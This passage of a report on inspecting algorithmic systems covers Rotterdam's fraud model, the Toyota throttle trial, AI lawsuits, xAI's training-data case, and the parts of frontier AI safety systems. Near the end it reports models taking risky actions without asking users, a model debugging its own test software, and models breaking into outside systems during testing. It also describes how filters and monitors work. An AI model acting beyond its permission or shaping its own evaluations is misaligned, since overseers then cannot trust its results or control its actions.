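BOSCO's code should contain the rule that decides an application, so someone who knows the law can check whether the rule follows it. Rotterdam's source code contained instructions for training a model, while the model file contained the resulting decision trees. Without that file, the journalists could have seen that the city used age, but not that being young raised a person's score. The ranking of variables did not reveal this either, because it showed only how much each variable affected the score, not whether it raised or lowered it.

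With the training data, the journalists could test the model on realistic people and see how few people in the data were young. They still needed the withheld labels to check whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others.

The code contained a script, which the city's handbook had left out, for checking whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

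*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that Rotterdam could have identified the model's biases before using it by examining its categories in light of Dutch welfare history. About 20 variables concerned language, which is closely linked to ethnic background. The list of variables alone would have justified questions about discrimination, though measuring their effect required the model.

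### Why Rotterdam stopped using the model

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, more than a year before it gave the file to journalists. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city says its own checks also found bias, which it could not remove despite changing the selection of variables four times.

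van Schie and colleagues write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the Lighthouse report. The journalists' own account puts the end of its use two years earlier, so their investigation cannot have caused the suspension. It did give the public a detailed explanation of how the model treated different people, and the city accepted the overall findings. Rotterdam promised "maximum transparency" for a replacement but declined to share details of the model it was developing.

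### SyRI and the French family-benefits score

SyRI, an earlier Dutch fraud-detection system, combined records from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret and had not given the judges information they could use to check its description of the system. The court treated this lack of transparency as an important reason for finding the law disproportionate. It did not order the state to release the model, so the case, like the one in Houston, ended the use of a system without revealing how it worked.

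In France, a records request revealed the formula behind a risk score for family-benefit recipients. A 2016 law counts source code among the public documents that authorities must release in certain circumstances, though FSFE notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, obtained older versions of the score from the national family-benefits fund and published its analysis in November 2023. A person's score rose if they had a low income, were unemployed, received the minimum-income benefit, or worked while receiving a disability allowance.

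Because this was a statistical formula, the group could read the direction and size of each effect from the code and weights, without the experiments needed in Rotterdam. The fund replied that the score was meant to find overpayments, which are more common when benefits depend on changing incomes. That could explain why the factors predict errors, but it does not settle whether poorer people should face more checks because their benefits have complicated rules.

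### Can claimants game a published fraud model?

The Dutch government said it kept SyRI's indicators secret because people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The French fund gave a similar reason for withholding the version of its score then in use. Someone who plans to cheat could learn which answers attract an investigation and avoid giving them.

This objection is weak in BOSCO's case because the conditions for the discount are already public and the program checks applicants against official records. Reading the code would help a cheat only if it mistakenly accepted people who did not qualify, and the ministry could correct that error once someone found it.

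A fraud model is different because the factors that raise suspicion are not set out in law. Some of the strongest factors in Rotterdam's model, such as age and first language, would be hard to exploit because recipients cannot change them. But recipients could misreport whom they lived with or how long a relationship had lasted. Anyone with the model file could also try different answers to see which lowered their score, much as the journalists did.

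Releasing only retired versions reduces this risk but does not remove it. About 70 percent of the variables in Rotterdam's 2017–18 model were still in the version used in 2020 and 2021, so people could learn something useful about a new model from an old one. The disclosures in Rotterdam and France do not show what happens when a government publishes a fraud model it is still using.

Rotterdam's figures suggest that if people had gamed the model enough to erase its advantage, investigators would have found rule-breaking in about 21 of every 100 cases instead of 32. Organised cheats might have pushed the rate even lower by giving answers that produced low scores. The city also selected some people at random, and knowing how the model worked would not have helped them avoid selection.

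The objection therefore supports withholding the exact model while it is in use, at least from the general public. It gives much weaker support for withholding a list of variables such as age and gender, or for keeping the model from a court. The Dutch state could have kept SyRI's indicators hidden from potential cheats by asking to show them to the judges in confidence.

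## Inspection in civil lawsuits, from Toyota's throttle code to ChatGPT's records

Civio could ask for BOSCO's code because a government ministry held it. People who sue a private company can get its records through discovery, the stage of an American civil case in which each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial. Injured drivers used discovery to examine the software that controlled Toyota's engines, and news publishers have used it to obtain 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

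### What each side must hand over

In federal court, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets parties obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not legally privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers how much is at stake, how important the material is, which side has access to it, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. State courts have similar rules.

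Trade secrecy usually affects how a company must give access more than whether it must. Rule 26 lets a judge forbid disclosure of a trade secret, but judges generally prefer a protective order, like the one that let eight lawyers read the COMPAS models in New York's parole case.

Plaintiffs need a claim that survives an early motion to dismiss and enough money for experts, but they do not have to show a fault before they inspect.

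### Toyota's electronic throttle

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own. Toyota blamed sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedals, but some drivers suspected the electronics. In older cars, a cable connects the pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the newer Toyotas, sensors measured the pedal's position and a computer controlled how far the throttle opened.

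The computer also ran fail-safes, routines designed to cut engine power when something went wrong. They are the closest older counterpart to an AI developer's safety mechanisms because they were meant to stop another part of the system from causing harm.

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Camry sped out of control and hit an embankment. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The car left 150 feet of skid marks. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, writes that the marks implied the throttle was open while she was braking (Koopman 2014).

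### NASA finds no electronic cause

The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA in 2010 to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles. NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the work and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that they had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The only mechanical causes the department recognised were sticking and trapped pedals.

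In NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), the engineers cautioned that a lack of proof that the throttle system caused unintended acceleration did not rule it out as a cause, because no reasonable amount of testing could show that software so complex had no errors. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, claimed more than NASA had established. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period," he said, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

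Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked with lawyers suing carmakers, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

### Inside the code room

Lawyers suing Toyota hired a team led by Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into machines. Toyota let the team read the engine-control code in a guarded room about the size of a hotel room, on computers with no internet connection. The experts could not bring in phones or carry paper in or out. These conditions were still far better than those first offered for TrueAllele, because the experts could analyse the code on computers and had about a year and a half to do it. Barr's report was about 800 pages long.

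At the Bookout trial in October 2013, Barr described how a small fault could disable several protections at once. The Camry's main processor ran about two dozen small programs called tasks. One of them, known in court as Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran many of the fail-safes. If corrupted memory stopped Task X, those fail-safes would stop too, and the throttle could stay where it was regardless of what the driver did with the pedal.

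Two other protections should have caught this. A "watchdog" was supposed to restart the processor if its software stalled, but Barr said it could fail to detect the death of individual tasks, including Task X. A second processor compared brake signals, and if the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X died, it would detect a mismatch within about a fifth of a second and close the throttle to idle. But if the driver was already braking when Task X died, the throttle would not close until they lifted their foot off the brake, which a frightened driver is unlikely to do.

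Engineers confirmed parts of this account by deliberately stopping the task in real cars. These tests showed that the failure was possible, but not that it had ever happened on the road. The death of Task X alone also did not explain Bookout's crash very well, because braking after the task died should have triggered the second processor's check. Press coverage of the trial, reproduced in Koopman's slides, refers to "Task X death in combination with other task deaths".

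Barr also criticised how Toyota had written the code. It had more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can change, and the function that calculated the throttle angle was too complicated to test properly. New Jersey's Supreme Court had discounted similar complaints about the state's breath machines because nobody had connected the untidy code to wrong results. Barr had a stronger case because he could also describe a particular failure and cite the vehicle tests.

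### Why the two reviews differed

| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The federal regulator | Lawyers suing Toyota |
| Main question | Had electronics caused the reported accelerations? | Was the software defective, and had it probably caused a crash? |
| Time | About ten months | About a year and a half |
| What the public could read | A partly redacted report | Trial testimony, but not the full report |

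The answers are compatible because software can have a dangerous design even if investigators cannot connect it to any reported incident, particularly when a failure leaves no trace in the car. The standards of proof also differed, since a civil jury had to decide only whether Bookout's explanation was more likely than not, whereas NASA was looking for a cause it could demonstrate.

Barr's team had more time and some better information. He testified that NASA had wrongly believed the main processor's memory had hardware that detected and corrected errors. Without that hardware, a single altered bit could stop a task. Toyota had estimated that the program used 41 percent of the stack, a part of memory that a program can corrupt by overfilling, but Barr put the figure at 94 percent.

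Barr was working for one side, which is a reason for caution. But Toyota's lawyers could cross-examine him and call their own experts, while nobody could cross-examine NASA's engineers about what Toyota had told them.

### The verdict and the settlements

On 24 October 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed jurors to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before they could do so. A dozen jurors stayed to discuss the trial, and the plaintiffs' lawyer Graham Esdale told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that they had been ready to punish the company.

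The verdict does not prove Barr's theory about Task X. The jurors did not have to identify a line of code, and Esdale said Toyota "just couldn't explain" the skid marks. But the code review gave the jury a way to connect the marks to a defect, which Bookout's lawyers could not have done with the marks alone.

Toyota had already agreed to a deal worth up to $1.6 billion to settle claims that the recalls had reduced the value of people's cars. Under the deal, some vehicles qualified for free brake-override systems, which cut engine power when a driver presses both pedals. After the Bookout verdict, the company began negotiating settlements in hundreds of injury cases. In March 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal investigation into misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals. None of these agreements required Toyota to admit that its electronics were defective.

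### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

The first large inspections of AI developers came from copyright suits. Authors and publishers wanted to know whether their work was in the training data, the text a model learns from. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on a protocol much like the one in the Toyota case. The authors' lawyers and experts could search the data in a secure room on a computer without internet access. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

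In a separate case in New York, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* and other publishers access to two virtual machines, computers that exist as software on its servers. The publishers' team spent more than 150 hours searching them. In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers said they had to repeat a lot of the work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested.

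Discovery often depends on the owner's search too. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta told copyright plaintiffs it had used nine magazine issues from a 17-year period to train an AI tool. A federal judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me". Bookout's experts could check Toyota's statements against the code, but plaintiffs who get only a list of training material need another way to tell whether it is complete.

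### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers also wanted to see what ChatGPT told its users. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted, though they had sought more. In October 2025, OpenAI instead offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

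Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the whole sample on 7 November. She considered the seemingly irrelevant conversations necessary for a complete analysis. An invented example shows why. Suppose ChatGPT copies news articles in 2,000 of the 20 million conversations:

`2,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.01%`

If a search for newspapers' names finds only 1,200 of 2,000 conversations that contain copying, the publishers will never see the other 800 and will put the rate of copying at 0.006 percent instead of 0.01 percent. They also need the conversations without copying to learn what people normally use ChatGPT for, which could help either side in an argument about fair use. A search for conversations that a safety filter had flagged would likewise leave out every harmful exchange the filter had missed.

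OpenAI's main objection was its users' privacy. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) pointed out that nobody had asked or notified the users, and questioned whether anonymisation would protect them. This concern is serious because people can reveal who they are through what they write. In 2006, reporters identified a woman from supposedly anonymous searches that AOL had published.

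AOL had put its data on the open internet, but OpenAI's logs would go to lawyers and experts under a protective order. In December, Wang refused to reconsider because OpenAI had not shown how users remained at risk with both protections in place, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

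The order covers users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. Among the five levels of access, these records resemble the results of a very large test that somebody else designed. The publishers can measure how often ChatGPT gave a certain kind of answer, but they cannot see the weights or filters that produced it.

### Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm

The lawsuits most directly relevant to safety mechanisms come from people who say chatbots contributed to deaths or mental illness. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. They also allege that the company compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to release the model before a competitor's product.

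OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its protective measures. The complaint could be so detailed because the family had his conversations from the start. But the conversations cannot show what score should have triggered action, who chose that threshold, or what OpenAI's staff knew about failures in long conversations. That information would be in test results, filter records and internal messages, which are proper subjects of discovery.

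No public ruling in *Raine v. OpenAI* appears to specify which of these records the company must produce, or to give the family's experts access to a filter or model. The family has also asked for quarterly audits by an independent monitor, which discovery would not provide. These audits would let the monitor check the safeguards after the case ended.

Discovery also burdens the people who sue. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with videos and eulogies. A company may have a legitimate reason to investigate other causes of a death, but requests like this could discourage families from suing.

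More lawsuits against OpenAI have followed. One was brought in March 2026 for a Pennsylvania woman who says long exchanges with ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric harm (Redmond, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, 2026). A Canadian mother has sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Florida sued in June, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

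In September, Florida sought an order barring OpenAI from building new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after the filing and would not resume without further safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. If the filing caused the pause, it changed OpenAI's conduct before any court had ruled on the request.

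### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

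The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which a private plaintiff can use only after losing money or property. They therefore claim that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Much of their evidence is already public, including executives' warnings and cases in which AI agents hacked other organisations' systems.

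Discovery could add internal evidence about whether the companies can control their models. California normally lets plaintiffs demand documents ten days after serving a defendant, so the nonprofits may already have been able to do so. But no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and there is no public sign that any has produced documents since. The companies could ask the judge to dismiss the case or postpone discovery. Even if the judge allows discovery, it may be limited to the practices the nonprofits call unlawful, since a request for every safety record at five developers would be hard to defend as proportionate.

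### What reaches the public

Material that one side gives the other in discovery normally stays between them. The public may see it if a party files it with the court, unless a judge seals it, and much of it becomes public if the case goes to trial. Bookout's case went to trial, so anyone can read testimony in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013). Barr's full report remained confidential, and other drivers settled without a public ruling on the software.

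In January 2026, Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle suits by several families, including one by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. They did not disclose the terms. A private settlement can spare a family a painful trial and pay them sooner, but then no judge or jury decides whether the safeguards were defective.

A settlement keeps less from the public when a ruling has already put the main facts on record. In the authors' case against Anthropic, a judge's June 2025 decision revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports the court's final approval.

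On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California refused to let OpenAI keep Jesse Van Rootselaar's chat logs entirely secret. Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. Survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The company had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without alerting police, and she opened another.

OpenAI cited Canadian privacy law, a police investigation and an American law on stored communications as reasons for sealing the records. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that none of them justified sealing everything, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley also refused to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's answers to a user who had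 identified herself as a minor were central to the case.

She did allow the parties to withhold conversations containing advice on making explosives or other weapons, and gave them 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those conversations. She ordered the release of the rest on 8 December. The logs should show how ChatGPT responded, but not why OpenAI's staff decided not to call the police.

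## xAI's challenge to California's training-data disclosure law

The authors suing OpenAI could search its training data only because they had a live case, and they had to do it in a secure room. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of AI that generates text, images, video or audio to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state three days before the law took effect. It argues that California is taking its trade secrets without paying for them and forcing it to speak.

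### What AB 2013 requires

The law, known as AB 2013, covers free and paid systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. The developer must post the information on its own website and do so again before each substantial update. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, a copy of the statute, lists twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

- the sources or owners of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
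- the types of data, the number of data points, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
- how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them.

Developers may give the number of data points as a general range. They don't have to publish the data itself, the source code or the model weights, so a reader learns roughly what went into a model but not how it reaches an answer.

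The statute requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define the term. Legislators chose it to replace a stricter requirement to describe each dataset, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. They added no protection for trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits suing to halt frontier AI development also rely on.

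### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It says they use public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens", the small pieces into which a model divides its data. OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018, and some of the data may be personal or copyrighted. The summary does not name any datasets or their owners.

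The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's summary as more structured. But PYMNTS reports in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that neither company came close to describing particular datasets.

xAI put its disclosure in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a document about catastrophic risks that xAI (2025) updated the day after suing. Like OpenAI, it names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from her drawings can find a type of source to investigate, but no list of works to search.

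These summaries show that two of xAI's main competitors thought they could comply without revealing anything valuable. They don't settle what the law requires, because the attorney general had issued no guidance when the companies posted them.

### Pesticide data and cigarette ingredients

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied it to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. It objected when a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose much of that data and use it in judging competitors' applications.

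The Court held that the data were property, but whether disclosure would take that property depended on what Monsanto had been entitled to expect when it submitted them:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
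| After 30 September 1978 | Warning that the agency might disclose the data | No |

Monsanto still did not get the 1978 law blocked, because it could claim compensation from the federal government afterwards.

The cigarette makers did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required them to report the additives in each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed its health department to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. Federal law already required ingredient lists, but kept them confidential and did not require companies to match ingredients to brands. The companies said competitors could copy their recipes from the Massachusetts lists. The federal appeals court in Boston struck the requirement down as a taking. Its lead opinion held that a possible public benefit was not enough to justify destroying valuable secrets.

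Reilly is xAI's best precedent for its property claim, but a First Circuit ruling does not bind courts in California. The list of additives by weight at issue in Reilly is also much closer to a recipe than a high-level summary of training data is.

### The property claim

xAI says in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that its trade secrets are the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It argues that the right to keep others out is the essence of a trade secret, so a law that ends secrecy takes the whole property. Alternatively, it asks the court to weigh the economic damage, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

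The company uses legal data as an example. Most developers might train a model on court websites, while one finds a less obvious source that makes its model better at law. How much a competitor gains depends on how precisely the developer has to describe that source, as these invented disclosures show:

| Disclosure | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|
| "Public web pages and licensed text" | Almost nothing |
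| "Court websites and licensed legal briefs" | Briefs may be worth buying |
| "900,000 briefs from a named supplier, with those under ten pages removed" | What to buy, where to buy it and how to clean it |

The third could well be a trade secret, but the first could hardly be one. AB 2013's general wording suggests something like the first or second, although a strict reading of "sources or owners" might require the supplier's name.

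On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal, of the Central District of California, denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have suspended the law while the case continues. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win. Bernal accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He also accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, according to PPC Land (2026). But xAI had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

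Corey Pickett had to explain why he needed code he had never seen. In this case xAI, as the owner, had to be specific, which is fairer because it knows what is in its datasets. It could ask to file the details under seal, so proving the secret need not make it public.

xAI's disclosures in Europe may make that proof harder. According to the blogger Maynard, its summary for Grok 4.5 under EU law gives categories of sources and broad ranges for the amount of data. xAI cannot claim that this information is still secret in California, so its case has to rest on finer details.

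### The speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and courts apply stricter tests to some speech laws than to others. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to that interest, and the state usually loses. For commercial speech, the state generally has to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Laws that require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures can face an even easier test.

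xAI wants strict scrutiny. It cites a 2024 victory by Musk's social-media company, X, over a California law that required reports on content-moderation policies. But those reports required a company to explain how it handled contested subjects such as hate speech, whereas AB 2013 mostly asks for facts about a product.

The company also argues that the state is trying to influence what Grok says by exposing "biased" data. Bernal rejected this because the phrase xAI relied on, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a labour federation's lobbying material. A state Senate analysis was a slightly better source for xAI, since it said the disclosures would help people identify and reduce bias. But the law does not tell a developer which data to use or what its model should say.

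Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. This is a reasonable answer to xAI's claim that consumers care only about performance, because someone choosing a medical chatbot might want to know whether it had learned from medical journals. A page as general as OpenAI's might not tell them. A vaguer summary puts trade secrets at less risk, but it is also less useful to the consumers whose interests justify the law.

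The judge did not decide whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), and PPC Land connects that phrase to the speech claim. A possibility was not enough for an injunction, but the speech claim came closer to success than the other two.

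### The vagueness claim

A law violates due process if it does not give people fair notice of what they must do. xAI complains that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that it leaves unclear whether a summary must be 100 words or 100 pages long. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He also held that a list of topics can give fair notice without being exhaustive. He found some questions, such as how the law treats systems built by other companies, too abstract because xAI had not said it ran any such systems.

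It is unclear how long a disclosure must be, but that uncertainty weakens xAI's property claim. If a page like OpenAI's satisfies the law, California has taken nothing of value. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, similarly argues that if the attorney general accepts the existing summaries, xAI would probably have to show why complying would burden it more than its competitors.

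### The appeal and the Colorado lawsuit

Bernal did not rule in his order that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker (2026) stresses. xAI could still present better evidence, but it first appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his court. The appeals court heard argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply with the law.

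Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI (now called SpaceXAI) on appeal could undo other AI disclosure laws. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard of review to laws that give the public accurate information about products (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

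The judges could also rule more narrowly, allowing some disclosure requirements and blocking others. In November, in another compelled-speech case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse-gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

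On 9 April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado's attorney general over that state's AI law, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026). The law, as passed in 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It required developers to give documentation to the businesses using their systems but did not make them disclose trade secrets, so a property claim like the one in California would be harder to make against the Colorado law.

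### What would strengthen a company's claim

A company would have a much stronger case if a state demanded details that a competitor could act on, such as a supplier's name or the exact mix of data. The company would also need evidence that the details were unusual and that competitors lacked them. Bernal's ruling gives such a state little protection, because he never had to decide whether taking a proven secret was lawful.

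The law's publication requirement also helps xAI's case, because competitors can read whatever the public can. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark anything confidential. By contrast, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A confidential filing with a regulator would avoid most of the competitive harm, but under Monsanto, if a state promises secrecy and later publishes the material, that may be a taking.

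xAI's expectation of secrecy is most plausible for the models it released before the governor signed AB 2013. xAI says it began work in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. It released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before the signing. By the time it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, it knew it would have to publish summaries, much as Monsanto knew the rules after 1978. xAI could reply that it had gathered some of the data for the later models before the law existed.

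Even for Grok-1, xAI relies on general trade-secret law rather than a promise from California. Monsanto could not rely on general law for the data it submitted before 1972, although a federal statute already punished officials who leaked trade secrets. But Monsanto had chosen to give its data to the government in return for permission to sell pesticides, whereas xAI had kept its dataset information secret and released Grok-1 when California did not require disclosure. A court could therefore reasonably give more weight to xAI's expectation of secrecy.

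## What frontier AI safety mechanisms consist of and who may inspect them now

California's AB 2013 requires summaries of a model's training data, which reveal almost nothing about what keeps the model from causing harm. In frontier AI developers' safety mechanisms, part of the decision logic is in the model weights, part is in ordinary code and settings, and part is in documents that staff are supposed to follow. Someone with a right to inspect only "the model" would miss much of that logic.

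### The parts of a safety system

Safety training makes the model itself more cautious. People or other AI models grade its sample answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) to make answers with good grades more likely. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, such as translation. Most leading developers keep these weights secret. Publishing them lets anyone study the safety training, but also lets anyone retrain the model to remove it.

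Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a long constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. A system prompt gives the model further instructions before the user's first message. These texts are easy to read, but they describe the behavior the developer wants, and the weights largely determine whether the model behaves that way. Civio faced a similar gap between the description of Spain's BOSCO program and its code.

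Filters are separate programs that check a user's request or the model's answer. Many are small trained models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Such a filter's logic consists of its weights, the threshold score at which it acts, and a rule for what it does next, such as blocking the message or alerting staff. An inspector could read the threshold score and the rule as easily as a benefits formula. Developers usually describe their filters in general terms and keep the settings secret, because the details could help an attacker.

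Monitors follow a model through a longer task and may check the reasoning it writes before answering or the commands it runs on a computer. A monitor can be another model, a fixed rule or both. A person may have to decide what to do about an alert, so an inspector would also need to know who reads the alerts and how quickly.

Test results are evidence of whether the other parts work. Each score depends on the questions, the tools available to the model and the version tested. Developers publish many results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking the user first. It also reported that staff had used the model to debug the software used to test it, which could have let a badly behaved model influence its results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from the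 same month, said that as a precaution the company was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity.

These admissions are useful, but the developer chose the tests and decided what to report. TrueAllele's early validation studies raised the same concern because the program's inventor helped write them.

A safety framework sets out which safeguards a model needs, given its test results. Managers apply it when they decide whether to release the model, so the logic of the decision is partly a written rule and partly their judgement. The largest American developers publish their frameworks but usually keep the internal discussion behind a release private.

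Incident records include activity logs, staff reports and later analysis of what went wrong. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Public accounts like these contain only selected parts of much larger internal records.

### What an inspector could learn

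| Part | Explanation | Documents | Testing | Expert inspection | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Why the model probably refused a request | Training aims and known failures | How often it refuses chosen requests | Internal activity linked to refusal or deception | Anyone can study the weights or retrain them |
| Policies and system prompts | Which rule applied | Full text and earlier versions | Whether the model follows the text | Whether the prompt in use matches the stated one | Users can compare answers with the policy |
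| Filters | That a filter blocked a message | Error rates and reasons for the settings | How often they block harmful and harmless text | The filter's weights, settings and code | Anyone can find faults, including attackers |
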